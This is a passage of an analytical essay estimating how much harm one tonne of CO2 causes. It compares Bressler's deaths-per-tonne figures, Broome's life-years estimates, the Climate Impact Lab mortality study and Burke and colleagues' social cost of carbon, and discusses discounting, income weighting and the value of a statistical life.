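| 2025, rising incomes protect people | 2300 | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,309 | 0.17 |
| 2025, vulnerability stays the same | 2300 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,542 | 0.50 |

The 2025 numbers are more consistent with each other than the 2021 ones. In the version with rising incomes, a pulse of 10 million tonnes causes 7 deaths in 2041. At the IPCC's value for warming, this implies about 1.6 million deaths a year per degree, or 2% of the roughly 75 million deaths likely that year. The mortality functions that Bressler uses give about 1.5% per degree before any new protection from income, which is reasonably close for a check this rough.

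Low and lower-middle-income countries account for 83% of the deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa has 42% of all the deaths and South Asia has 33%, while Europe and the Americas have 2% each. India has the largest share of any country, at 22%, but Niger and Somalia suffer most for their size. Together they have about 7% of the deaths and 0.5% of the world's people.

The headline estimate of deaths per tonne fell by 39% between the 2021 and 2025 papers. The fall is larger over a comparable period, because the 2025 figure includes two more centuries of deaths. With rising incomes, only half of the deaths in the 2025 figure occur in the first hundred years, or 0.69 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne by about 2125. This is less than a third of the 2021 figure, even though the 2021 count stops 25 years earlier.

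Bressler attributes the differences to the lower emission path, the better climate model and mortality functions that respond to local climate and income. If the 2021 figure was too high for its own curve, part of the fall corrects that error and is not due to the new evidence. A 2021 figure consistent with that curve would have been somewhat lower than the new one, even on a much hotter path.

The later version, in Bressler's July 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Life, Death, and Pigouvian Taxes*, repeats the 83% share and leaves the money values unchanged. In the January paper, he knew of only one earlier estimate of deaths per tonne, his own. Other researchers have checked parts of the calculation. For example, on a very high emission path, the Climate Impact Lab projects a 5.1% rise in the world's death rate by 2100, and the functions in Bressler's 2025 model give 4.4%. But this compares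 total deaths, and a model can give a plausible total and still give a doubtful figure per tonne, as the 2021 figure shows.

### The emission path and the time horizon

In the 2021 model, a tonne does half as much damage on the low-emissions path, because warming stays below the range where damage rises steeply. Climate Impact Lab finds that total mortality costs at the end of the century are about 84% lower under moderate emissions than under continued high emissions.

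How much the path affects the deaths from one more tonne depends on the shape of the mortality curve. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) use a straight line for heat and cold deaths combined in each of ten world regions. With a straight line, a given fraction of a degree of extra warming kills the same share of people whether the world has already warmed by 2 °C or 4 °C.

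The curve used for the 2025 estimate is much closer to a straight line than the 2021 curve. Without the extra protection that income provides, Bressler and colleagues project that the death rate will rise by 1.8% by the end of the century on a moderate emissions path and 6.2% on a very high one. That is about 1.5% per degree of warming above the 2001–2020 temperature on the moderate path and 1.9% on the very high one. The halving in the 2021 model is therefore a poor guide to how much a tonne's harm would fall if the world cut its emissions.

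The year of emission also makes little difference. Bressler calculated the deaths caused by later tonnes to estimate the effect of an American climate law. With rising incomes, the figure falls from 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ deaths for a tonne emitted in 2025 to 1.20 × 10⁻⁴ for one emitted in 2050. Treating decades of a person's emissions as if they all happened in one year therefore causes little error, at least between 2025 and 2050.

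The time horizon matters much more. The 2021 count stops in 2100 because none of its three source studies went further, but yearly deaths from the pulse were still rising then. In the 2025 model with fixed vulnerability, they keep rising until 2166, when 10 million tonnes cause 17 deaths a year, so stopping at 2100 leaves out most of the harm.

Counting deaths to 2300 includes more of the harm but requires assumptions about the incomes, numbers and health of people nine generations away. A reader who doesn't trust projections beyond a century can count only the first half of the deaths in the version with rising incomes. That gives one death per 14,600 tonnes, or 0.09 deaths from the average American's lifetime emissions.

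### Protection from rising incomes

The 2025 result changes almost threefold depending on whether rising incomes are assumed to protect people from heat, and there is little evidence that they do. Richer people can buy air conditioning, avoid outdoor work in the hottest hours and move out of the hottest parts of a city. To estimate how much this helps, Bressler and colleagues fitted an equation to Gasparrini's projections for 23 countries. The equation uses a country's warming, the temperature of its hottest month and its income to predict the rise in its heat deaths. They then applied it to the rest of the world.

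In a country whose hottest month averages 30 °C, each doubling of income reduces the rise in the death rate per degree of warming by about 0.85 percentage points. The coefficient is −0.041 with a standard error of 0.022, which just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. The equation with income predicted left-out data better than the three simpler ones, which is a fair reason to prefer it. But a sample of 23 countries is too small to show whether income's protective effect is large, small or close to zero.

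The estimated effect also comes from comparing rich and poor countries at a single point in time. Rich countries differ from poor ones in their hospitals, housing and age structure, and a country whose income doubles won't necessarily come to resemble them in all three. By the end of the century, the assumed protection cuts the rise in the death rate by about a third. Over the period to 2300, it removes 65% of the deaths, because projected incomes keep growing.

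The location of the 23 countries matters even more. They include Finland, Moldova, Brazil, China, Thailand and Vietnam, but none are in Africa or South Asia. Three quarters of the deaths in the 2025 estimate fall in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, so most of the result comes from extrapolating to places that the underlying data don't cover. For Niger, the fitted equations give a rise of 25.5% in the death rate by the end of the century on the very high path, with a 95% interval from 6.5% to 44.5%. The fit is loose even for some hot countries in the data. Gasparrini's projections for Thailand, Mexico and Vietnam on that path are well above the fitted values.

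The protection may still be real, since people who can afford air conditioning do use it, and it would be strange to assume that nobody adapts for 275 years. One death per 7,309 tonnes is the better of the two estimates, but the evidence on income is compatible with anything between that and one per 2,542.

### Fewer deaths from cold

One of the three sources for the 2021 curve, the WHO report, left out cold deaths, an omission that would make the harm of a tonne look larger. But when Bressler dropped that report and fitted the curve to the other two studies, which count both heat and cold deaths, the central figure rose slightly, from 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.38 × 10⁻⁴.

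In the 2025 model, a few cold, rich countries benefit slightly on balance from milder winters. Bressler estimates that every 713,000 tonnes of CO2 emitted saves one life across those countries and causes 99 deaths in the rest of the world.

In the model, rising incomes reduce the number of people killed by extra heat but not the number saved by milder winters. As people grow richer, the lives saved therefore offset a larger share of the heat deaths. Bressler and colleagues left income out of the equation for cold because they tested whether it changes the response and found no sign that it does in the 23 countries.

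If better heating and housing will protect future people from cold anyway, warmer winters will prevent fewer deaths than the model assumes, and the true harm per tonne will be higher than 1.37 × 10⁻⁴. The same asymmetry helps explain why the uncertainty range still extends below zero when the model includes rising incomes. India has more of the expected deaths than any other country, yet its 90% range runs from a small number of lives saved to more than twice the central estimate. With vulnerability fixed at today's level, India's whole range is above zero.

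## Counting the years of life lost

Bressler counts every death equally, so a heatwave death adds one to the total whether the victim is a man of 90 with a month to live or a girl of five. Measured in years of life lost, his death counts as a twelfth of a year and hers may count as seventy years.

In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) prefers to count years of life in good health, a unit health economists already use to compare treatments. He argues that whole lives are the wrong unit even for a single person. Saving a life means extending it, which is good only because a longer life is better than a shorter one. If so, the lives saved can't all be worth the same, because some people gain far more time than others.

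Counting life-years gives less weight to the deaths of old people, and to deaths in countries where people tend to die young. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and James Hammitt object that valuing everyone's years equally is unfair to people with a low life expectancy. Broome replies that the unfairness is in the situation, and that richer countries should correct it by redistributing to poorer ones. That seems right if the aim is to measure how much people lose. Broome also accepts that his unit is only approximate, since some healthy years go better than others.

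Life-years are harder to count than deaths because they require more information. Of two 80-year-olds who die in the same heatwave, one might have had six months left and the other fifteen years, and a death certificate doesn't record the difference.

### Broome's estimates of 2012

In his 2012 lecture, Broome used David Frame's calculation that 800 tonnes of CO2 warm the air by about half a billionth of a degree. He combined this with WHO predictions of deaths from climate change and concluded that one lifetime's emissions shorten other people's lives by "some months" in total, or a day or two for each year of a rich person's emissions. His book *Climate Matters*, from the same year, puts the loss from a lifetime's emissions at more than six months of healthy life, and on BBC Radio 4 in 2013 he said "six months or so".

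These figures roughly agree. A day or two lost for each of eighty years comes to between 80 and 160 days, or about three to five months. At 10 tonnes a year, that is 2.4 to 4.8 hours of life per tonne of CO2. Six months of life lost from 800 tonnes is 5.5 hours per tonne.

The lecture doesn't show how it converts warming into months of life lost, but its figures imply a rate. If half a billionth of a degree takes away half a year of life, a full degree takes away a billion life-years, or 10 million a year for a century. The WHO's later projection of about 250,000 extra deaths a year gives the same 10 million if each victim loses forty years and the deaths result from about one degree of warming. Forty years is plausible for malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea, which mostly kill young children. So six months is a fair reading of the WHO's numbers, but like them, it leaves out harms such as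 war and mass displacement.

### The Climate Impact Lab's mortality study

Broome's later estimates use much better data. In 2022 the economist Tamma Carleton and colleagues at the Climate Impact Lab, a group of economists and climate scientists, published the final version of the mortality study that Bressler had used in draft. They matched records of 399 million deaths in 41 countries, home to 55% of the world's people, with daily local temperatures. They estimated how much a district's annual death rate rises when a hot or cold day replaces a mild one.

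Compared with a day at 20 °C, a day with an average temperature above 35 °C adds 4 deaths per million people to the year's total, and a day at −5 °C adds 3.

Most of the victims are old. Among people over 64, one day above 35 °C adds 47 deaths per million. If this group makes up a tenth of the population, its deaths would account for all 4 of the extra deaths per million across the whole population. Heat also tends to kill by worsening illnesses that people already have, so many victims probably had fewer years left than others of their age. Counting deaths instead of life-years therefore makes temperature look worse relative to other causes of death.

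To cover places without records, the researchers estimated how temperature's effect on death rates varies with income and usual climate. Among older people, a day above 35 °C causes 5 fewer deaths per 100,000 in the richest third of places than in the poorest third, and 7.9 more in the coldest third than in the hottest. Houston and Seattle are both rich, but Houston has at least eight days a year averaging above 29 °C, while Seattle has less than one. A day above 30 °C causes 1.8 more deaths per 100,000 older residents in Seattle than in Houston. The team then divided the world into 24,378 regions of about 300,000 people each and used each region's income and climate to estimate how temperature affects its death rate.

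The researchers used the same method to estimate adaptation. As Seattle warms, the model moves its response towards Houston's, and as a poor city grows richer, its response moves towards that of richer cities with a similar climate. Protection costs money, but nobody has a full record of what people spend on it, so the researchers inferred the cost from people's choices. If people in Seattle could protect themselves as well as people in Houston do but haven't, the extra protection presumably costs more than it is worth to them.

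This relies on comparisons between places, as Bressler's estimate of the protection from income does. Both have the same weakness, since a warmer Seattle may not adapt to heat as Houston has. But the lab's records are far more extensive than projections for 23 countries, and they show the response to heat directly.

The team ran the projections to 2100 with 33 climate simulations. The table gives the results for continued high emissions, with 4.5 °C of warming.

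| Assumption | Extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 |
|---|---|
| People respond to temperature as they do now | 221 |
| Incomes grow | 104 |
| Incomes grow and people adapt to the new climate | 73 |
| The same, with the cost of adapting expressed as deaths | 85 |

The 73 deaths per 100,000 are about as many as all infectious diseases cause today. By 2099, the death rate rises by 107 per 100,000 in low-income countries and falls by 25 in high-income ones, where milder winters save more people than heat kills. Under moderate emissions, with 2.4 °C of warming, the total is about 14 instead of 85.

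Assumed economic growth alone removes more than half of the 221 deaths from the estimate, even without any adaptation to the climate. If poor countries don't become as rich as assumed, the true toll will be much higher.

### Working back from money to hours

The lab published the dollar cost of the deaths from one more tonne of emissions, but not the number of deaths or life-years lost. Bressler explains that the researchers converted deaths into money before fitting the function they use to estimate the effect of a pulse of emissions. The pulse calculation therefore never produces a number of deaths.

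Broome tried to recover the missing quantity. In principle this is a single division:

life-years per tonne = money value of the life lost per tonne ÷ money value of one life-year

He used a table from the study's online appendix that values a year of life equally for everybody in the world. The headline figures assign more money to a year of life in a rich country, so one dollar of damage could mean a few minutes of life in Norway or several hours in Niger.

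Even with equal values, the division gives the right answer only after some corrections. The largest is for discounting, which reduces the value of later losses by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a tonne does $20 of damage and a life-year is worth $100,000. Dividing gives 0.0002 years, or about 1.8 hours. But if the lab discounted at 2% a year and all the deaths occur in fifty years, the $20 is the discounted value of $54 of damage, which is 4.7 hours of life. If they occur in a hundred years, it is the discounted value of $145, or 12.7 hours. Anyone working backwards therefore has to assume when the deaths happen.

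If the value of a life-year rises as people grow richer, the calculation has to reverse that increase too. It also has to subtract the cost of adapting, which isn't lost life and makes up about 13% of the total on the high-emissions path.

Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, summarises his first attempt to estimate this harm, the 2021 chapter *How much harm does each of us do?* He estimates that the average American's lifetime emissions cause other people to lose six or seven years of life if the world does very little about climate change, and about half a year if it makes a moderately strong effort. He calls the estimate very tentative.

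*Utilitarianism and Climate Change* (Broome, 2023) estimates an expected total of about 4 hours of life lost across the world's population per tonne of CO2, in a scenario Broome considers plausible. For a European who emits 560 tonnes, that makes 2,240 hours, or 93 days, which he rounds to three months.

The table converts all of these estimates to hours per tonne. For the 2021 figures it uses Bressler's total of 1,276 tonnes for an average American.

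| Estimate | Lifetime CO2, tonnes | Life lost in total | Hours per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, lecture | 800 | 3 to 5 months | 2.4 to 4.8 |
| 2012, *Climate Matters* | 800 | more than 6 months | more than 5.5 |
| 2021, moderate response | 1,276 | half a year | 3.4 |
| 2021, weak response | 1,276 | 6 to 7 years | 41 to 48 |
| 2023 | 560 | 3 months | 4 |

The figures in four of the five rows are close. The 2021 figure for a moderate response and the 2023 figure both come from the lab's results, so they are not independent. The 2012 figures have a separate basis, but their agreement with the others is partly luck. The WHO's projection, at least in its later version, includes many children who lose decades each, whereas the deaths in the lab's results are mostly of old people who lose a few years.

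### Why the world's response matters so much

Broome's two figures for 2021 differ by a factor of thirteen, and the lab's death rates account for a factor of about six. Each degree of warming up to 2.4 °C adds an average of about 6 deaths per 100,000 people to the toll in 2100, counting the cost of adapting. Each degree between 2.4 and 4.5 °C adds an average of 34, nearly six times as many. Temperatures would also keep rising after 2100 if the world did little, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

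The figure of six or seven years of life lost assumes a much hotter world. The moderate case now looks closer to what will happen, because median warming in the projections behind Bressler's 2025 estimate is just over 2 °C by 2100.

The death rates also provide a rough check on Broome's figure of 4 hours per tonne without using money. In a world of ten billion people, 6 deaths per 100,000 is 600,000 deaths a year for each degree of warming. One tonne warms the planet by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C, so it causes 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths a year. If each victim loses ten years, that is about a minute and a half of life lost a year, which adds up to 4 hours after 170 years. The warming from a tonne does last that long, so Broome's figure is the right size, though the check is too rough to distinguish 4 hours from 2 or 8.

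Broome argues that the harm will not continue much longer than this, even though about a fifth of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries or millennia. People already live in climates from the tropics to the polar regions, and death rates rise when temperatures depart from what people in a place are used to. Once warming stops, people will gradually adapt to the new average temperature, and it will no longer cause deaths.

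The lab's results only partly support this. Getting used to a hotter climate reduces projected deaths by 29%, from 104 to 73 per 100,000. Further adaptation after warming stops might reduce them more, but nobody has observed a population that has fully adapted. If some of the harm never fades, the 4-hour estimate is too low.

The statistical uncertainty is larger still. For a tonne emitted on the moderate path, the middle half of the lab's estimates of the monetary cost runs from a net benefit to a cost about three times the mean. Applying the same proportions to Broome's figure, the middle half would run from about 6 hours of life gained to 12 or 13 hours lost.

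### Converting Bressler's deaths into life-years

Multiplying Bressler's deaths per tonne by an assumed number of years of life lost per death gives a figure that can be compared with Broome's hours. Ten years would be reasonable if the victims were in their seventies and in ordinary health, and forty if they were in early middle age. At Bressler's 2025 figure of 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne, ten years per death gives 0.00137 life-years per tonne, or 12 hours.

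| Bressler's 2025 estimate | Deaths per tonne of CO2 | Hours per tonne at 10 years per death | Hours per tonne at 40 years per death | Years per death that would give 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes protect people | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 48 | 3.3 |
| The same, first hundred years only | 0.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 | 24 | 6.6 |
| Vulnerability stays the same | 3.93 × 10⁻⁴ | 34 | 138 | 1.2 |

Bressler's main estimate is twelve times Broome's if each death takes away forty years of life, and three times Broome's if it takes away ten. The ages in the lab's records make ten years a much better assumption. The 560 tonnes emitted by Broome's European would then take away about nine months of life instead of three.

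The remaining factor of three could have several causes. If most people killed by heat are already ill, they may lose three years each instead of ten, which alone would close the gap. Bressler also counts deaths up to 2300, and counting only the first hundred years lowers his figure to 6 hours. The lab assumes that both adaptation to a hotter climate and higher incomes will protect people, while Bressler's mortality functions change only with income. Given these possible causes, the threefold difference doesn't show that either estimate is wrong.

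Both estimates leave out deaths from hunger and infectious disease, which matters more when counting life-years than when counting deaths. Suppose that for every ten old people who die of heat five years early, climate change also kills one child who would have lived another sixty years. Including the child raises the number of deaths by a tenth but more than doubles the years of life lost, from 50 to 110.

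## Putting the damage in money

Counts of deaths and life-years leave out failed harvests, flooded houses and bigger electricity bills. To include them, economists convert every kind of damage into money. The total damage from one more tonne of CO2, discounted to the year of emission, is the social cost of carbon. Estimates published since 2022 run from $185 to nearly $12,000. Most of that spread depends on whether economists assume that a hot year permanently slows an economy, and on how much money they assign to a poor person's death.

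### Building a social cost of carbon

The calculation starts from the same pair of model runs as the mortality cost of carbon. Bressler writes the remaining steps as a sum over years:

SCC = Σₜ DFₜ × MDₜ

MDₜ is the extra damage per tonne in year t, added up over all countries. In each country it equals the number of extra deaths times the money value of a death, plus the other damage, which in Bressler's model means crops, energy bills and sea level rise. DFₜ is the discount factor, the fraction of a dollar of damage in year t that counts in the year of emission, t₀. At a constant discount rate r, it is

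DFₜ = 1 / (1 + r)^(t − t₀)

Suppose a tonne does $10 of damage every year for a century, or $1,000 in all. At a discount rate of 2%, the first year's $10 counts as $9.80 and the hundredth year's as $1.38, and the total is $431. At 1% the total is $630, and at 4% it is $245.

Many economists let the discount rate depend on economic growth, using the Ramsey formula r = ρ + ηg. In this formula, g is the growth of consumption per head, η measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and ρ is the rate at which wellbeing is discounted merely because it comes later. Nicholas Stern preferred a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 1, while William Nordhaus preferred 1.5% and 2. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, Stern's discount rate is 1.6% and Nordhaus's is 4.5%. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is then worth $204 today at Stern's rate and $12 at Nordhaus's. The social cost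 of carbon changes less, because much of the damage comes sooner. Bressler finds that Stern's choices raise it about fourfold.

The growth term has a decent justification, since a dollar will probably matter less to richer people. A large ρ is much harder to defend when the question is how much harm somebody does. With ρ alone, a death in a hundred years would count as less than a quarter of a death today at Nordhaus's 1.5%, and as nine tenths at Stern's 0.1%.

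### The bill for one lifetime

In 2012 Broome put the damage from a lifetime's emissions at $19,000 to $65,000. If he assumed his usual 800 tonnes, that is $24 to $81 per tonne. In 2022 Rennert and colleagues estimated $185 per tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, but this gives little independent support to the $185 estimate because both rely on the same climate model and the same projections of population and income. The value also rises with the year of emission, and Bressler reports that the EPA's figures for a tonne emitted in 2030 are between $219 and $238.

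The table multiplies each value by the 1,276 tonnes that Bressler attributes to an average American. It doesn't adjust for inflation, and it treats a lifetime's emissions as if they all happened in one year.

| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of CO2 | Dollars for 1,276 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Broome, 2012 | 24 to 81 | 30,000 to 104,000 |
| Rennert and colleagues, 2022 | 185 | 236,000 |
| EPA, 2023 | 190 | 242,000 |
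| Burke and colleagues, 2026 | 1,013 | 1,290,000 |

The estimates have risen since 2012 partly because newer models give deaths more weight. Older models gave them little or no identifiable weight, while in the newest ones deaths make up 50% to 80% of the damage under the EPA's method. Burke and colleagues don't count deaths, so the more than fivefold jump in the last row has a different cause.

### How Burke and colleagues reach $1,000 a tonne

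In *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*, Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) estimate how warming affects a country's total economic output, rather than estimating each kind of damage separately. They used national output per head from 1961 to 2019 to test whether a country's economy grows more slowly during and after a year that is unusually hot for that country. Comparing each country with itself removes permanent differences between countries, such as Norway being both cold and rich. They also accounted for shocks that hit every country in the same year and for each country's long-run trend.

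They found that a hot year cuts output in countries with an average temperature above about 15 °C, and that output does not recover for at least ten to fifteen years. An earlier study by Burke, whose data ended sooner, found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. In colder countries the effect is weak and uncertain.

The total damage depends greatly on whether output recovers after each loss. For example, an economy growing at 2% a year might lose 0.1% of its output each year to a small, permanent rise in temperature. If it recovers from every loss, after eighty years it is 0.1% smaller than it would have been. If it never recovers, its growth rate falls to 1.9%, the losses accumulate, and it ends up 7.5% smaller. Economists call the first case a level effect and the second a growth effect. Burke and colleagues assume a growth effect in their main estimates.

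To price a tonne of emissions, the calculation estimates how much it warms each country, lowers that country's growth accordingly, and adds up the lost output in a scenario with fairly high emissions. Past damage accrues interest at the discount rate, so at 2% a year, a $100 loss in 1990 counts as $181 in 2020. Future damage is discounted at the same rate, so a higher rate makes past damage count for more and future damage for less.

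Nature Asia reports that a tonne of CO2 emitted in 1990 caused $180 of damage by 2020 and will cause another $1,840 by 2100. Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990* gives the social cost of carbon as $1,013. This is lower than the 1990 figure, probably in part because a tonne emitted now has thirty fewer years to do damage before the count stops in 2100.

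The most quoted estimate is for flying. Stanford's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* reports that one extra long-haul flight a year from 2010 to 2020 causes about $165 of damage by 2020 and about $25,000 between 2021 and 2100, at a 2% discount rate. The uncertainty range for the $25,000 is $6,000 to $77,000. These totals are for the whole decade of flights. Burke and colleagues count 2 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for each year's flight, or about 20 tonnes in total, so the damage is about $1,250 a tonne and $2,500 a flight.

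The largest economies lose the most in dollars, although poorer countries lose a larger share of their income. By this method, American emissions since 1990 have done more than $10 trillion of damage. Nearly $3 trillion of that fell on the United States itself, compared with $500 billion on India and $330 billion on Brazil, according to Stanford.

### Why the same flights used to cost $5,500

Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage Consistent with a Social Cost*, estimate that the same decade of flights would cause about $5,500 of damage at the same discount rate. A tonne emitted in 1990 had done $4 of damage by 2020 and would do another $327 by 2100.

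In the working paper, a hot year slowed growth only in that year. The published version adds the effects on growth over the next five years, which raises the estimated damage directly. In the model without these delayed effects, a warm year also appears to help cold countries, many of them rich, which offsets some of the damage. With the later years included, that benefit shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. The estimated damage up to 2020 from a tonne emitted in 1990 rose 45-fold, from $4 to $180, while the estimate of its future damage rose less than sixfold.

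The change is sensible because, if hot years have delayed effects, a model that leaves them out gives a biased answer, while one that allows for too many years is only less precise. Burke and colleagues kept adding years until the total effect stabilized. But the estimate grew 45-fold when they improved one equation, which suggests that the old number was not well established and that the new one may also change with further improvements.

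Nature published the referees' reports with Burke's replies. One referee wrote that the estimates were highly sensitive to the assumed link between temperature and economic growth, and cited work by Nath, Ramey and Klenow, whose estimates are about a tenth of those from Burke's earlier method. In one intermediate draft, the social cost of carbon exceeded $2,000 a tonne, about twice the published value.

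A different referee questioned whether the losses are permanent. The data can show that output stays down for ten or fifteen years, but Burke and colleagues assume that it never recovers, and they apply this to the rest of the century. Under that assumption, a hot enough country's economy can shrink every year until it has almost disappeared. The referee thought it more cautious to let losses last only as long as the historical record supports.

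In response, the team calculated how much the social cost of carbon falls if growth starts to recover ten years after a hot year. It falls by 70% if the recovery takes five years, 65% if it takes ten, and 55% if it takes twenty. These cuts would reduce the $1,013 estimate to roughly $300 to $460 a tonne. That is about twice the estimate by Rennert and colleagues, instead of about five times, but nobody has evidence that settles whether economies eventually recover from a hot year.

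The main estimates also assume that people never get better at coping with heat. Burke and colleagues defend this by showing that the response to temperature has barely changed since the 1960s. A referee replied that people had little reason to adapt while the damage was small, and will have far more reason if it is nearly as large as the paper predicts. This objection seems right, because a forecast of losses of thousands of dollars a tonne should allow for people spending money to avoid them.

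Newell, Prest and Sexton raised a more basic doubt. They tested many possible equations by how well each predicted economic growth in years that hadn't been used to fit it, and the best predictors gave much less support for a link between temperature and growth. Burke and colleagues responded by testing equations on simulated data in which they had set the true effect themselves. The equation that predicted best got that effect wrong, even though another equation got it right. This shows that the best predictor can be misleading, but it leaves open whether Burke and colleagues' own equation is right about the real world.

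### The retraction of a similar study

In April 2024 Nature published *The economic commitment of climate change*, in which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research also estimated how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. A network of central banks and financial supervisors built the paper into its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

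Two critiques published in August 2025 questioned the paper's data and method. One traced much of the effect to faulty figures for one country, Uzbekistan. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) confirms that its three authors withdrew the study in December 2025 and plan to submit a new version. Retraction Watch quotes the notice, which calls the necessary changes "too substantial for a correction".

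The retraction shows how easily one bad series of figures can change a global estimate of this type, but it doesn't refute Burke and colleagues, who use national data and a different equation. The retracted paper was more cautious than theirs on one point. A referee cited it to Burke as an example of a method that assumes economies recover, then tests whether they don't.

The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) argues that banks and governments should use a range of studies instead of relying on one. It notes that one common method leaves out deaths and sea level rise, while another leaves out wildfire smoke and effects on growth. Burke and colleagues' figure of $1,013 misses nearly all the harm from heat deaths, because most people killed by heat are old and retired, and their deaths barely reduce output. Rennert and colleagues' figure of $185 includes those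 deaths but not the lasting slowdown in growth. Each figure omits damage that the other counts, so if both kinds of damage are real, the total is higher than either.

### What a death is worth

Bressler's 2025 model gives four values for a tonne of CO2, ranging from $237 to $11,839. All four are based on the same deaths in the same countries and the same crop failures, and they differ only in how that damage is converted into money.

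The conversion starts from the value of a statistical life, the money value of avoiding one expected death. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that is expected to kill one of them a year. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, the total extra pay for one expected death. The EPA's estimate for Americans in 2020 is $10.05 million. Poorer people accept less money for the same risk, and economists commonly assume that the value rises in proportion to income. On that assumption, it would be about $250,000 in a country with a fortieth of American income.

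In its 2023 report, the EPA valued each death according to the country where it happens. Bressler calculates that, on this basis, an average death in Europe counts the same as 29 deaths in Niger, and a death in Ireland the same as 76. Most of the deaths are given a low value, because 83% of them are in low and lower-middle-income countries. The resulting estimate is $237 a tonne.

The next method values every death equally, at what a person with the world's average income would pay. American agencies and the British government likewise use one value for rich and poor within their own populations. Applying the same approach to the whole world gives $380.

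Income weighting counts a dollar lost by a poor person as a larger loss than a dollar lost by a rich one. It multiplies each loss by

w = (y / y_ref)^(−η)

where y is the income of the people who suffer the loss and y_ref is a reference income. If η is 1, a loss to people with a fortieth of the reference income gets a weight of 40. With the American average as the reference, a death valued at $250,000 then counts as $10 million, exactly as much as an American's. The result is $3,567 a tonne. In words, emitting a tonne reduces wellbeing by as much as taking $3,567 from an average American.

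Prioritarian weighting gives extra weight to the wellbeing of people who are badly off, in addition to the extra weight on their dollars. This produces a figure of $11,839. Bressler knows of no government that uses this method.

| Treatment of lives and losses | Dollars per tonne of CO2 | Dollars for 1,276 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Lives valued in proportion to national income | 237 | 302,000 |
| All lives valued at the world average | 380 | 485,000 |
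| Income weighting, in an average American's dollars | 3,567 | 4.6 million |
| Prioritarian weighting, in an average American's dollars | 11,839 | 15.1 million |

The largest value is 50 times the smallest, whereas Stern's discounting and Nordhaus's differ only by a factor of four. Bressler concludes that the treatment of rich and poor lives now matters more than the discount rate, which economists have argued about for decades.

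But part of the jump from $380 to $3,567 is only a change of unit. Bressler proves that income weighting and equal valuation give the deaths the same monetary value if η is 1 and both are expressed in the dollars of a person with the world's average income. Americans have nearly four times that income, so the same loss comes to nearly four times as many of their dollars. The rest of the increase comes from giving more weight to damaged crops and other losses in poor countries, and probably from a choice of η above 1.

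A rough check shows that thousands of dollars per tonne is not an extravagant figure. Multiplying Bressler's 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne by the American value of $10.05 million per death gives $1,377 per tonne, without discounting or counting any other damage. Anybody who thinks a death in Niger is as bad as a death in Ohio, and accepts the American value for the death in Ohio, should start from about that figure.

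The unit still matters when a person decides how to respond to the harm. If η is 1, losing $3,567 harms an average American about as much as losing $90 harms someone with a fortieth of the income. The larger sum measures the harm in the American's own money, but it would greatly overstate the amount needed to compensate a very poor person.

### Broome's objection to willingness to pay

In his 2024 paper on the value of life, Broome rejects the EPA's method. What people will pay for safety depends on how much they value money as well as how much they value their lives. An American man might pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of death when a woman in Niger would pay $250. She may offer less only because $250 would buy a large part of her family's food for the year, so the gap doesn't show that her life is worth a fortieth of his. Each sum compares life with money for one person. Dollars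 are a poor measure for comparing one person's life with the other's, because a dollar doesn't have the same value to both of them.

People's own willingness to pay to reduce a risk is still the right measure when the same people pay for the protection and benefit from it. If the government of Niger taxed its people to buy safety at the price Americans are willing to pay, they would lose money that they need more for food, medicine and schools, and by their own judgement they would be worse off.

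This defence fails for emissions, because the person who burns the fuel and the person who dies are usually different people. Economists then appeal to the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. They treat redistribution as a separate job, which governments can do better through taxes and aid. If a flight is worth $300 per tonne of emissions to the passenger, and the victims would accept $237 per tonne for the harm, the flight is a net gain to the world by this test.

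That is a coherent measure of efficiency but a poor measure of harm. The passenger does not send anyone the $237, so it does nothing for the victims. Bressler also finds that the EPA's calculation doesn't strictly pass its own test. The agency adjusts incomes for local prices, since a dollar buys more in Niger than in New York, so its totals are not sums that anyone could actually pay. A policy can show a net benefit in those units even though the winners could not afford to compensate the losers at market exchange rates.

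The income-weighted figure is the most defensible of the four as a measure of the harm one person does to others, subject to the caution about its unit. The $237 figure measures something narrower, roughly what the victims would pay to be spared, and it is low mainly because they have so little money.

### What the figures leave out

Bressler's model covers crops, energy use, sea level rise, and deaths from heat and cold. Burke and colleagues cover economic output. According to Stanford, their estimates miss or underweight other harms, including lost species, lost homelands and some extreme weather.

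Estimates of the social cost of carbon have also left out damage to the sea. Eos' *With the ocean included the social cost of carbon doubles* describes a study led by Bernie Bastien-Olvera that adds damage to marine ecosystems and gets a cost nearly twice as high. Inside Climate News' *Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles the Cost of Climate Change* puts the losses from dying corals, disrupted fisheries and wrecked coastal buildings at nearly $2 trillion a year. The doubling applies to the model the researchers used. Adding the same dollar amount per tonne to an estimate of $1,013 or $3,567 would raise it by a much smaller percentage.

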